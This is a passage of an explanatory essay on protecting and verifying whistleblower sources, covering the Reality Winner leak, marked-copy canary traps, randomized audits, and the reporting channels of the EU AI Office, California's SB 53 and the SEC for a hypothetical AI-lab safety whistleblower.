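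The Intercept didn't know who its source was, so it had to check whether the document was genuine. An FBI agent described its two checks under oath in Garrick (2017), *Application for a Search Warrant*. On about 24 May a reporter texted photographs of the pages to a government contractor he already knew, and told him they had come in the mail with an Augusta, Georgia, postmark. The contractor thought they were fake. On 30 May the outlet contacted the NSA and gave it a copy, which an official there verified.

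The first check gave a wrong answer, and the contractor also told the NSA about the reporter's messages. Someone who still works for the organisation in question, or sells to it, may feel obliged to report what they see. The expert Platformer consulted about the food-delivery hoax was a former engineer with no such ties.

Garrick's account makes it possible to separate the clues that came from these checks from those that the agency already had.

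| Clue | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| A copy of the report had left the building | The Intercept's request to the NSA |
| Someone had printed it and carried it out by hand | Creases visible in the copy that The Intercept supplied |
| The sender had mailed it from Augusta, where Winner lived | The reporter's messages to the contractor |
| Six people had printed the report, including Winner | The NSA's access records |
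| Only Winner had exchanged emails with The Intercept | The NSA's audit of the six people's desk computers |
| She had searched for the report, which had nothing to do with her job | Records of her computer use |

The last three clues were probably enough to identify her. Her emails to The Intercept had nothing to do with the leak. In March she had written from a personal account, apparently to ask for transcripts of a podcast, and the outlet had confirmed her subscription. But the emails singled her out because none of the other five had written to The Intercept.

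The outlet's request started the audit, but publication would have started it a few days later, with the same records. The copy did more harm than the request alone because its creases led the agency to look for people who had printed the report rather than everyone who had opened it. The postmark showed the right town, though Garrick doesn't say whether it helped investigators find her.

Early commentary also focused on microdots, tiny marks that some printers add to a page. According to Mic's *The 'Intercept' faces criticism after arrest of suspected NSA leaker Reality Winner*, the dots reveal when someone printed a document and which printer they used. Garrick doesn't mention them in his account of the search, and the NSA already had a record of who had printed the report.

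An affidavit only has to justify a warrant, so it may leave out other methods investigators used. The Intercept warned in its *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) that the government's documents contained "unproven assertions and speculation". But two days after the warrant application, Agent Garrick swore in his *Criminal Complaint* (2017) that Winner had admitted printing and mailing the report.

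A month later, in *First Look to Support Defense of Reality Winner in Espionage Act Prosecution* (2017), The Intercept's editor-in-chief wrote that its practices "fell short" and that it should have taken greater precautions. She also argued that asking the affected institution for comment always risks exposing a source. The Intercept (2020) denied that its errors had caused the arrest. The outlet has an interest in that conclusion, but the access records support it. Its mistakes still gave investigators information it could have withheld, since a reporter can ask whether a report exists without handing over the creased pages or naming the town on the postmark.

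### Marked copies

A company can also make each copy of a document slightly different, so that the text identifies the person who received it. In the simplest version, described by The Intercept (2022), one space after a sentence stands for 0 and two spaces stand for 1, so *n* sentences give 2ⁿ possible versions. Orrery would need twelve sentences, which give 4,096 versions, to send a different one to each of its 4,000 employees.

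Elon Musk said in October 2022 that Tesla had marked emails with different spacing to catch an employee who leaked information in 2008, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Explains How Tesla Caught Employee Leaking Data*. The employee had written to the blog Valleywag that Tesla had only about $9 million in cash, and apologised four days later. But Musk's biographer Ashlee Vance wrote that Musk found him by retyping the letter, printing it and searching the printer logs for a document of similar size. The Sunday Times and Gawker reported that investigators took fingerprints from a printout near a copier. Musk's account also doesn't explain how a letter the employee wrote himself would contain Tesla's spacing, unless he had pasted in text from a marked email.

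There is a better account of a trap that failed. Gawker reported in 2009 that Musk had sent each Tesla employee a slightly different version of an email he expected someone to leak. Some copies had "I am" where others had "I'm". Tesla's general counsel then apparently forwarded his own copy to the whole company, so employees could compare it with theirs or leak it instead.

Retyping a document removes marks in the spacing, font and lookalike characters, but not marks in the wording, and even a short quotation can preserve some of those. Suppose Orrery's memo has twelve places where the wording varies between two versions, and a newspaper quotes a passage that contains three of them. Only one employee in eight received that combination. If 60 people had the memo, seven or eight remain as possible sources.

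Comparing two people's copies can reveal identifying marks, but the nonprofit then needs a second source. Even an email sent to a group address could be different for each recipient. The Intercept described a hypothetical system that puts one employee at a time in the group, sends that person a unique version, and then replaces them with the next employee.

Paraphrasing protects a source against wording planted to identify them, but not against a planted fact. A company can give one suspect a made-up detail, such as a false launch date, and wait for it to appear in the news. Asking a second source could show that the detail is false or that nobody else has heard it, but the company might hear about the question. This is another reason to publish only the details the story needs.

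Marking no longer takes much work. EchoMark (2024) sells software that adds invisible marks, unique to each recipient, to company emails. The company says a customer used it to find a leaker within minutes, but the claim is unconfirmed because it comes from a press release that doesn't name the customer.

The file that preserves the DKIM signature on Dana's email also preserves any marks, so she should give it only to someone who will check it in private. If the nonprofit publishes a paraphrase, readers have to trust the nonprofit's claim that the signature is valid.

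### Leak investigations at OpenAI

Careful paraphrasing also gives limited protection against an employer that can search its own documents by meaning. In February 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relayed a report that OpenAI's security team gives published articles to an internal version of ChatGPT with access to company documents, Slack messages and emails. The tool reportedly looks for files and channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The report relied on one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

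Such a tool would list the people who could have known, much like the NSA's list of six. Investigators would then need to narrow the list, and an obvious way is to check who had contact with outsiders.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* described an investigation that followed much the same course and led OpenAI to dismiss the three safety researchers. On 1 September 2026, The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Within weeks, OpenAI opened a leak inquiry and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Security officers found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom investigators suspected of passing on the information. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers a week later.

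OpenAI said it had not fired the three researchers for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about a safety proposal. The Information's story put people with known outside contacts under suspicion, and its source may not have been among them.

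Two of the researchers said that OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages as a reason for firing them. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. Newsrooms often recommend Signal to sources, so using it to protect the contents of a conversation can count against a source.

### What a request for comment is worth

A company's answer can be good evidence, so a recipient shouldn't rule out asking. Suppose the nonprofit thinks Dana's memo is equally likely to be genuine or forged, and asks Orrery about it. The percentages below are invented.

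| Orrery's answer | Chance of it if the memo is genuine | Chance of it if the memo is forged | Chance that the memo is genuine after this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms it | 30% | 1% | 97% |
| Declines to comment | 50% | 29% | 63% |
| Denies it | 20% | 70% | 22% |

A confirmation is strong evidence because a company has little reason to accept a damaging forgery as its own. The NSA's answer settled a question that the contractor had answered incorrectly. A refusal to comment reveals little, and a denial is reliable only if the company is honest and the press officer knows the facts.

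Asking Orrery may also be the only way to learn that Dana is mistaken. If another team repeated eval 7 and the model passed, Orrery has the records and a good reason to produce them. A nonprofit that doesn't ask could publish a false accusation even if the memo is genuine.

The cost to Dana depends on how the nonprofit puts the question.

| What the nonprofit asks Orrery | Whom Orrery would suspect | What a confirmation would settle |
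|---|---|---|
| Why does the new safety report list eleven tests when the last one listed twelve? | Nobody, since both reports are public | That Orrery left a test out |
| Did the model fail eval 7 in the spring? | The 60 people with access to the results, and anyone they told | The first of Dana's claims |
| Did managers agree at a meeting to leave out the failure? | The five people at the meeting | The claim of concealment |
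| Is this photographed memo genuine? | Whoever had that copy | That the memo is Orrery's, but not that it is right |

The first question is the best place to start. If Orrery says it dropped the test because the model failed it, the nonprofit doesn't need to ask the second.

### How recipients can limit the harm

The nonprofit could hide its question about eval 7 in a survey, asking Orrery and other AI developers for the result of every safety test and whether anyone repeated it. But a company can answer a broad question vaguely, and the nonprofit may then have to choose between accepting that answer and asking something more revealing.

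**Paraphrasing** removes marks in the wording and hides Dana's own phrases. It also gives readers less to judge and makes it easier for Orrery to say the nonprofit misunderstood. If an exact quotation is essential, a sentence that Orrery sent in identical form to thousands of people is safer than one from a memo sent to 60.

**Delay** gives the story time to spread inside the company, but it helps less against access records. The Intercept contacted the NSA three weeks after Winner printed the report on 9 May, and the agency could still list everyone who had printed it. Waiting would have protected her only if many more people had printed it too, or if the agency had deleted its records.

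Having several documents can protect a source or expose her. If Dana also has a slide that 900 people saw, the nonprofit can ask Orrery about the slide without mentioning the memo. But if the nonprofit mentions two documents that 60 people each could open, Orrery will look for people who had access to both, and there may be only eight of them.

**Consent for each step** matters because the source usually knows better than the recipient who else had access to the information. Even though Dana has agreed to talk, the nonprofit should ask her before it shows the memo to an expert, quotes it or contacts Orrery, and it should show her the exact wording of its questions. She may misjudge the danger, because few employees know what their company's computers record, but she can warn the nonprofit that only five people were in the meeting.

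The Intercept couldn't ask Winner because the document arrived without a name or any way to reply. A source who wants a say in how a recipient checks her report therefore needs to provide a way to write back, such as a lawyer or an anonymous account that she opens away from work.

### Audits that hide individual reports

A regulator has a further problem, because inspecting a company may itself reveal that somebody spoke, and paraphrasing can't hide an inspection. Richter and Kusner propose choosing audits partly at random, so that a company can't tell whether a report led to its audit.

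In their model, an auditor oversees several firms. At each decision it collects any new reports and picks one firm to audit, which clears that firm's pending reports. The firms never see the reports, only which firms the auditor picks and when. Richter and Kusner assume that Orrery knows exactly how the auditor chooses and knows about every other report, so the only thing it doesn't know is whether Dana filed hers. A method that protects her from an employer that knows this much also protects her from one that knows less.

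Suppose there are ten firms and no other reports, and the auditor always picks the firm with the most reports, breaking ties at random. If Dana stays silent, all ten firms are tied at zero and Orrery has a 10% chance of an audit. If she reports Orrery, an audit is certain. An audit of Orrery is therefore ten times as likely if she reports.

The paper measures protection with a number called δ (delta), between 0 and 1, where lower values protect the source better. For any set of audit decisions A, it requires

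P(A if Dana reported) ≤ P(A if she did not) + δ

and the same with the two cases exchanged. Suppose that, before any audit, Orrery puts the probability that Dana reported at π. The requirement then limits how much the audits can improve its chance of guessing right:

improvement ≤ min(π, 1 − π) × δ ≤ δ/2

With δ = 0.1 and π = 50%, Orrery would be right half the time without looking at the audits and at most 55% of the time after looking. If it initially thought there was a 10% chance that she had reported, it could guess "no" and be right 90% of the time, and the audits could raise this to at most 91%.

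These limits are averages over all possible outcomes. A method that exposed Dana completely one time in ten and revealed nothing otherwise would also satisfy the requirement with δ = 0.1. A regulator should therefore ask how bad the worst cases are, as well as the value of δ.

**The simple random method** is a version of randomised response, a technique that survey researchers devised in the 1960s for embarrassing questions. With probability *p* the auditor ignores the reports and picks a firm at random. Otherwise it picks the firm with the most reports. For ten firms and δ = 0.1, the calculation goes like this:

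1. If nobody has reported, Orrery's chance of an audit is 0.1.
2. If Dana alone has reported, its chance is (1 − *p*) + 0.1*p*.
3. The difference is 0.9(1 − *p*), which must not exceed 0.1, so *p* must be at least 0.889.
4. The auditor picks a firm other than the most-reported one with probability 0.9*p*, which is at least 0.8.

The auditor thus picks the wrong firm at least 80% of the time, compared with 90% if it always ignored the reports. The setting that Richter and Kusner prove to be safe for any number of audits, *p* = 10/10.1, gives an error rate of about 89%. The method does no better if Orrery has a thousand reports against it and the others have none, because the auditor ignores the reports just as often.

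**The counting method** adds the randomness to the counts instead. The auditor keeps a separate count of pending reports for each firm, adds a random number to each count, and audits the firm with the highest total. The random numbers hide the effect of a single extra report, but not of a large lead.

For a single decision with δ = 0.1, the noise needs a standard deviation of about four reports. A report stays in the count until the firm's next audit, so if the noise were completely new for each decision, a company could average it out over many decisions. The method therefore carries earlier noise forward. Each decision uses a new random number plus 1/2 of the previous one, 3/8 of the one before, 5/16 of the one before that, and so on. By the paper's figures, the standard deviation is about 10 reports after 100 decisions without an audit of the firm and 13 after 1,000, so accuracy is only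 slightly lower after the much longer period.

Noise of that size still hides small differences. If there are ten firms, the standard deviation is 13 and all the reports concern Orrery, the auditor picks the wrong firm about 73% of the time with 10 reports, 20% with 32 and less than 1% with 64.

Richter and Kusner tested both methods in simulations. The first simulation covered single decisions among 5 to 200 firms, with leads of up to 128 reports. The counting method's error fell rapidly as the lead grew, while the simple method's hardly changed. The second simulation covered 1,000 decisions among 50 firms, with δ = 0.1. One firm received an average of one report per decision, and the others averaged 0.2 each. The counting method performed close to the level of an auditor who always picks the most-reported firm, and the simple method did much worse.

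The simulations made the simple method pick at random about 99.99% of the time, although the paper's own proof shows that 99.8% is enough for 50 firms. This put the method at a slight disadvantage, but using 99.8% would barely have changed its error of about 98%.

A bigger problem is that there may be too few reports about AI developers. In the second simulation, the auditor received almost 11 reports per audit. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's collection contains 16 anonymous reports from the whole industry, though a regulator could receive more confidential ones. With two or three reports about Orrery, the counting method's result would be almost random. The method also gives every report the same weight, so a detailed warning about a dangerous model counts as much as a complaint about paperwork, and a rival could inflate Orrery's count with invented reports.

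The guarantee applies to each report rather than to each person. If Dana files three reports, δ rises from 0.1 to 0.3 for her, and Orrery's possible improvement rises from 5 to 15 percentage points. To keep it at 5 points for people who file up to three reports, the auditor would have to set δ at about 0.033, which would roughly triple the noise.

Richter and Kusner also assume that the auditor is trustworthy and doesn't leak the reports, and they had no data from real audits to test the method on. They warn that it doesn't protect against leaked access logs or an audit with too narrow a scope. If the inspectors' first question at Orrery is about eval 7, choosing the firm at random doesn't protect Dana. To protect her, they would have to ask every firm, including those nobody had reported, about all its safety tests.

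## What recipients are able to investigate

An auditor that picks companies at random needs the right to inspect them. The nonprofit that Dana wrote to has no such right. If Orrery ignores its questions, the nonprofit can publish what it has, drop the matter or, with Dana's consent, pass her report to someone with more power. How much a recipient can do for her depends on whether it can force a company to hand over documents, whether its staff could understand them, whether it has to tell her anything, and whether it can question her without knowing her name.

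| Recipient (late 2026) | Power to compel documents | Technical staff | Duty to reply | Way to question an anonymous source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, but few compared with the developers | Progress updates through the tool | Secure inbox |
| California Attorney General | Yes, by subpoena | Mostly lawyers | None under the state's AI law | Through a lawyer, or an account the source opens |
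| Developer's internal channel in California | Already holds the records | The best informed of all | Monthly updates | An anonymous process, which the employer runs |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes, by subpoena | Lawyers, accountants and economists | None during an investigation | Through the source's lawyer |
| Member of Congress | Only through a committee | Very few | None | Through a lawyer or the member's staff |
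| Newsroom | None | Rarely | None | Signal or a secure submission system |
| Nonprofits such as Psst and the AI Whistleblower Initiative | None | Lawyers and outside experts | Only what they promise | Their own tools and lawyers |

### The EU AI Office

In November 2025 the European Commission opened a web form for insiders to report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Reports go to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can all use the form (Pingen, 2025, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous.

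On paper, this recipient suits Dana best. The AI Act lets the office demand documents from a model's developer and evaluate the model itself, if necessary with access to its source code. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers only began on 2 August 2026, when insiders also gained legal protection against retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). When someone used the form in December 2025, the office could not yet make the company respond to the report.

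The office is also small for the industry it supervises. In 2025 the Commission put its staff at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and assistants as well as technical specialists. The Act's duties apply to models that a developer has placed on the EU market, so they may not cover a warning about a model the company uses only internally. That could exclude much of what Mills's sources described. Dana's model is already on sale, and if Orrery sells it in Europe, the office could ask for the records of eval 7.

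The EU's Whistleblowing Directive requires national authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) welcomed the form as proof that an EU-level body can commit to the same directive. It also noted that insiders often don't know whether they should be worried, and that they could now anonymously ask experts to evaluate their concerns. AIWI wrote this when the form was new, and the Commission's page about the form doesn't list the number of reports received, so outsiders can't yet judge how well it works.

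### California, New York and Illinois

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It protects employees who warn the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, and it bans contracts that prevent such warnings. The protection applies only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that the developer poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

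Dana runs safety tests, so she probably qualifies as a covered employee. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so if eval 7 measured such a risk, a report that hid the failure could break that rule. A salesperson who came across the memo would have to rely on the state's older, more general whistleblower law. An anonymous source who claims protection as a covered employee also reveals that they are one. At Orrery, that might reduce the possible sources from 4,000 people to a few hundred or fewer.

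Large developers must also run their own channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. They must send the reporter monthly updates on the investigation and brief their officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any whom the report accuses. Orrery could check Dana's claims faster than any outside recipient, because it has the results, the people who produced them and the minutes of the meeting. But it also has a motive to identify the reporter, and access logs that could help it do so.

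California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public under SB 53, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company. The office and the Attorney General must each publish a yearly summary without names starting in January 2027, so in late 2026 California has no official count of reports by AI employees.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on developers to report their own incidents to the state within 72 hours, so it does little for an employee who thinks her company is hiding something. She would depend on the state's general labour law, which protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to the public but usually expects them to try telling their employer first. Illinois widened its general Whistleblower Act in 2025 to cover such dangers, and its Attorney General can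 now sue employers who retaliate. These general protections help a source after her employer has identified her, but they don't give a recipient any new way to ask her questions.

### What happens to 26,000 tips

The SEC publishes far more about its caseload than any AI regulator. It received about 26,000 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2026 and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to The Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). But the totals are hard to interpret because two people sent a large share of the tips in earlier years.

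| Year to September | Tips | From two individuals | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 18,000 | about 7,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

The 2023 figures come from Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, the 2024 figures from NAVEX's *Two individuals distorted the SEC Office of the Whistleblower report*, and the 2025 figures from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They were flat for a year, then rose by about a third.

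In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, the SEC listed the staff of its whistleblower office on 30 April 2024 as a chief, three supervisors, 16 attorneys, an accountant, a paralegal, an analyst and a programme specialist. Tips in 2025 came to about 1,700 for each of those 16 attorneys, but the attorneys don't read them all, because much of the office's work is assessing claims for rewards. Investigators work in the enforcement division, which lost many staff in 2025 and 2026. The agency brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, the fewest since 1991, according to The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026). The division's new director said he was "comfortable" with its current staffing.

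Most tips lead to no public result. Orrick (2026) reports that in fiscal 2025 the SEC received 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds, closed 1,095 matters without enforcement action and brought 456 actions. Some of those matters began years earlier, so the figures don't give a success rate, but they suggest that only a few tips in a hundred ever become an investigation. The Legal 500 notes that the SEC hasn't published comparable figures for 2026.

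Tipsters seldom hear what became of their reports. The SEC can refuse a reward because its enforcement staff never received the tip or didn't use it. Dana would not be able to tell either outcome from an investigation in progress.

If the SEC did take up Dana's report, she could help it in ways that depend little on whether it trusts her word. In one case from the 2025 report, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to the investigators, pointed them to key witnesses and documents, and helped them prepare subpoenas. Dana could do the same. With her help, the SEC could demand the results of eval 7 and any rerun between March and June, which might fill ten pages, instead of "all safety documents," which might fill 100,000. The SEC would still need a reason to act, such as evidence that Orrery misled investors about its model's safety, and someone who could explain what the ten pages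 meant. The Legal 500 lists an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics among the enforcement division's new units, but the name alone doesn't show that anyone there could assess a safety test.

### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In June 2024, lawyers complained to the SEC about contracts that OpenAI had asked its staff to sign. Their letter to the agency's chair described their clients as "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to AP's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The lawyers said OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* reported the law firm's argument that the agreements potentially broke SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede people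 from reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

This report was easier to check than Dana's. The claim was about the wording of documents, so anyone with a genuine copy could read the clause without having to decide whether the source had been in the right meeting. OpenAI had also given such agreements to many people, so a copy of the standard text would not identify the source.

The hard question was how many people had signed such terms, and whether OpenAI had ever used them to keep somebody from going to the SEC. Only OpenAI's files could answer that. The complaint's other recipients had no way to get at them:

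- Grassley received the letter and wrote to Sam Altman on 1 August 2024 that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures. But a single senator can't issue a subpoena, and Grassley's party was then in the minority, so he could only ask.
- The Washington Post got the letter from Grassley's office and published the story. It couldn't even establish whether the SEC had opened an investigation, although the whistleblowers' lawyer said the agency had responded, according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*.

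The SEC had the power and was using it against other companies at the time. The SEC (2024) reported 11 enforcement actions that year against people and firms that had impeded whistleblowers, more than in any earlier year. One carried an $18 million penalty, and none was against OpenAI. The agency's leadership changed in January 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results* found whistleblower-rule cases "notably absent" from that year's results.

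More than two years after the complaint, the SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over the agreements. It may have closed the matter without comment, still be investigating, or never have started. The whistleblowers may know more than the public does, but the SEC has no obligation to tell them the status of the matter.

The publicly visible change came from a journalist, a recipient with no legal powers. In May 2024, before the complaint, Kelsey Piper published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements in Vox. OpenAI then said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and release most former employees from theirs. Publication worked because readers could judge the wording for themselves. It would probably work less well for Dana's memo, since Orrery could say that the line "eval 7: fail (see note)" doesn't mean what she thinks.

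A member of Congress can also gain power after a report arrives. Grassley became chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2025, which gave him a route to subpoenas, and that May he introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Elizabeth Warren, who has criticised the SEC's decline in enforcement, is likely to lead the Senate Banking Committee in 2027, according to The Straits Times. A source who writes to a senator who doesn't chair a committee may have a more useful contact after the next election. But she should expect the senator's office to share her letter. Grassley's office gave the whistleblowers' letter to AP and the Post. The whistleblowers' lawyers may well have wanted this, but a source who wrote to him alone might not.

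### Newsrooms and nonprofits

A newsroom or nonprofit can't compel anyone to cooperate, but it can investigate conduct that doesn't fall under a statute. The AI Office needs a possible breach of the AI Act, and the SEC needs a connection to securities. If Orrery's behaviour is reckless but legal, or concerns an unreleased model, a reporter may be the only recipient who can use the information.

Psst offers encrypted storage and contact with lawyers. AIWI lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts whether something is dangerous, which is useful to someone like Dana before she decides whether to report. For instance, an expert could tell her whether a single failure in 200 attempts at eval 7 is normal.

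A nonprofit can also prepare a report for a recipient with more power. It can establish how Dana knows each claim, work out which records would confirm or refute it, and send the AI Office a page listing those records. This reduces her anonymity very little, since the nonprofit already knows about the memo, and it could save the office weeks.

### Questioning someone without a name

Reality Winner's envelope gave The Intercept no way to ask her anything. Systems for two-way anonymous contact solve this by giving an address to the case instead of the person. Their details vary, but they usually work like this:

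1. Dana opens the form at home on her own computer, preferably through Tor, and writes her report.
2. The system opens a case and gives her a long random code, or a case number and a password. It doesn't ask for an email address or phone number.
3. She copies the code onto paper and closes the page.
4. An investigator reads the report and leaves a question in the case's inbox, such as how many attempts eval 7 allows.
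5. Dana returns, enters the code, reads the question and answers it. She can also add documents.
6. They continue until the investigator has enough information or one of them stops.

The code keeps her name out of the case and shows the investigator that the answers come from whoever sent the report, or from someone who has her code. The investigator would have no such assurance that two unsigned letters about eval 7 came from the same person.

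Many newsrooms use SecureDrop, which works in roughly this way over Tor. The AI Office's inbox lets whistleblowers follow the progress of a report and answer questions anonymously, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The web address that Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives for the inbox belongs to Integrity Line, a commercial reporting service, so a source apparently has to trust that company's software as well as the office.

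Contact is most likely to fail between the fourth and fifth steps. The system has no address for Dana, so it can't alert her when an investigator has asked a question, and she has to remember to look. She might check twice in the first week, find nothing and give up, a month before an overworked investigator opens her file. She might lose the paper with her code on it, and the system can't safely send her a new one because it doesn't know who she is. She might also be frightened, or have left Orrery and stopped caring.

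These losses compound with each exchange. If there is an 80% chance that the source returns to answer each message, a case that needs three exchanges has a 51% chance of getting all of them (0.8³), and a case that needs five has a 33% chance. An investigator who put all five questions in the first message would have an 80% chance of getting the answers. Giving Dana a date to check back would probably help too, and SB 53's monthly updates give anonymous reporters a regular reason to return.

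Lost contact may also account for much of the gap that NAVEX found between confirmation rates for named reports (50%) and anonymous ones (34%). Suppose that anonymous reports are true just as often as named ones, and that a third of anonymous reporters stay in touch. Investigators would confirm 50% of the reports from that third, the same rate as for named reports. If they confirmed 26% of the reports from people they couldn't reach, the overall rate would be

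1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 26% ≈ 34%

which is the rate that NAVEX found. The one-third and the 26% are invented, and the true explanation could be a mixture of lost contact and weaker reports. But a recipient who treats 34% as the share of anonymous reports that are true is probably underestimating them. This affects a lot of reports, since about 52% of those made in the US were anonymous in NAVEX's 2025 edition, according to the employment law firm Littler.

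Reports of imminent threats to people, animals or property had the highest confirmation rate of any kind, 83%, according to NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026). This is probably because investigators can go and look. They can check whether a fire exit is blocked without contacting the caller again, whereas a report that managers hid a test result takes several rounds of questions.

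### Triage when false tips are cheap

Whistleblower lawyers say AI is leading to a surge of tips that may eventually generate "compelling" cases, according to Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*. The lawyers earn their living from such cases, so they may be optimistic. The SEC's total number of tips fell slightly between 2025 and 2026, but if the two prolific senders wrote less in 2026, tips from everybody else may have risen.

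Those two people show that flooding an agency with tips doesn't require skill at forgery. The SEC was able to attribute the 12,000 tips to them and treat the tips accordingly. It can also permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous claims for rewards, as it did with five claimants in 2025. Neither response works against someone who sends each report under a new invented identity and never asks for money.

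Proofs of employment could help an office that receives more reports than it can examine. Suppose it receives 1,000 reports a month, 100 of them from real insiders, and has time to examine 200. If it chooses at random, an insider's report has a 20% chance of being examined. If somebody then uses AI to send 4,000 fake reports a month, the chance falls to 4%.

Now suppose that 60 of the 100 insiders attach a proof of employment and that 1% of the other 4,900 senders, or 49 people, fake or borrow one. The office can examine all 109 reports with a proof and has time for 91 of the remaining 4,891. Overall, it examines about 61 genuine reports instead of four. But for the 40 insiders who couldn't produce a proof, or judged it too dangerous, the chance that their report is examined falls from 4% in the unsorted pile to less than 2%.

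A recipient should therefore use a proof to move a report up the queue, but never require one before reading it. Requiring one would also exclude good reports from outsiders. The SEC accepts tips based on a person's independent analysis, so an outsider could send it something like HonestAGI's comparison of two models. Proofs without nullifiers also wouldn't stop an employee from sending 12,000 reports, each with valid evidence that she works at Orrery.

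Such proofs would be more immediately useful for the EU form. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, the AI Office accepts anonymous reports only from people with a professional connection to a developer. Everyone else must use a separate form and give their identity and contact details. But an anonymous form can't by itself verify that connection, and in its description of the whistleblower tool, the Commission asks for supporting documents but doesn't mention proof of employment. A proof that revealed only the employer's domain would let the office check most employees' eligibility without learning their names. Contractors and shareholders are also eligible but might not have a work account to prove.

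A proof is also less useful to a recipient that has the power to investigate the report itself. If Dana's report names eval 7 and the month of the test, the AI Office can demand the results, and it doesn't matter much whether she works at Orrery or came across the memo by chance. If the report were a hoax, the office would have made one unnecessary formal request, and Orrery would have spent an afternoon answering it. The nonprofit can't demand the results, so it depends far more on who she is and how she knows.

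The office can't safely send such a request for every plausible report, however. Rivals could use invented tips to keep Orrery's lawyers busy, and a narrow request could expose a genuine source. Asking every developer for all its test results each quarter would avoid both problems, but the office, with about 125 staff, would soon have more results than it could read and would need someone like Dana to tell it which to read.
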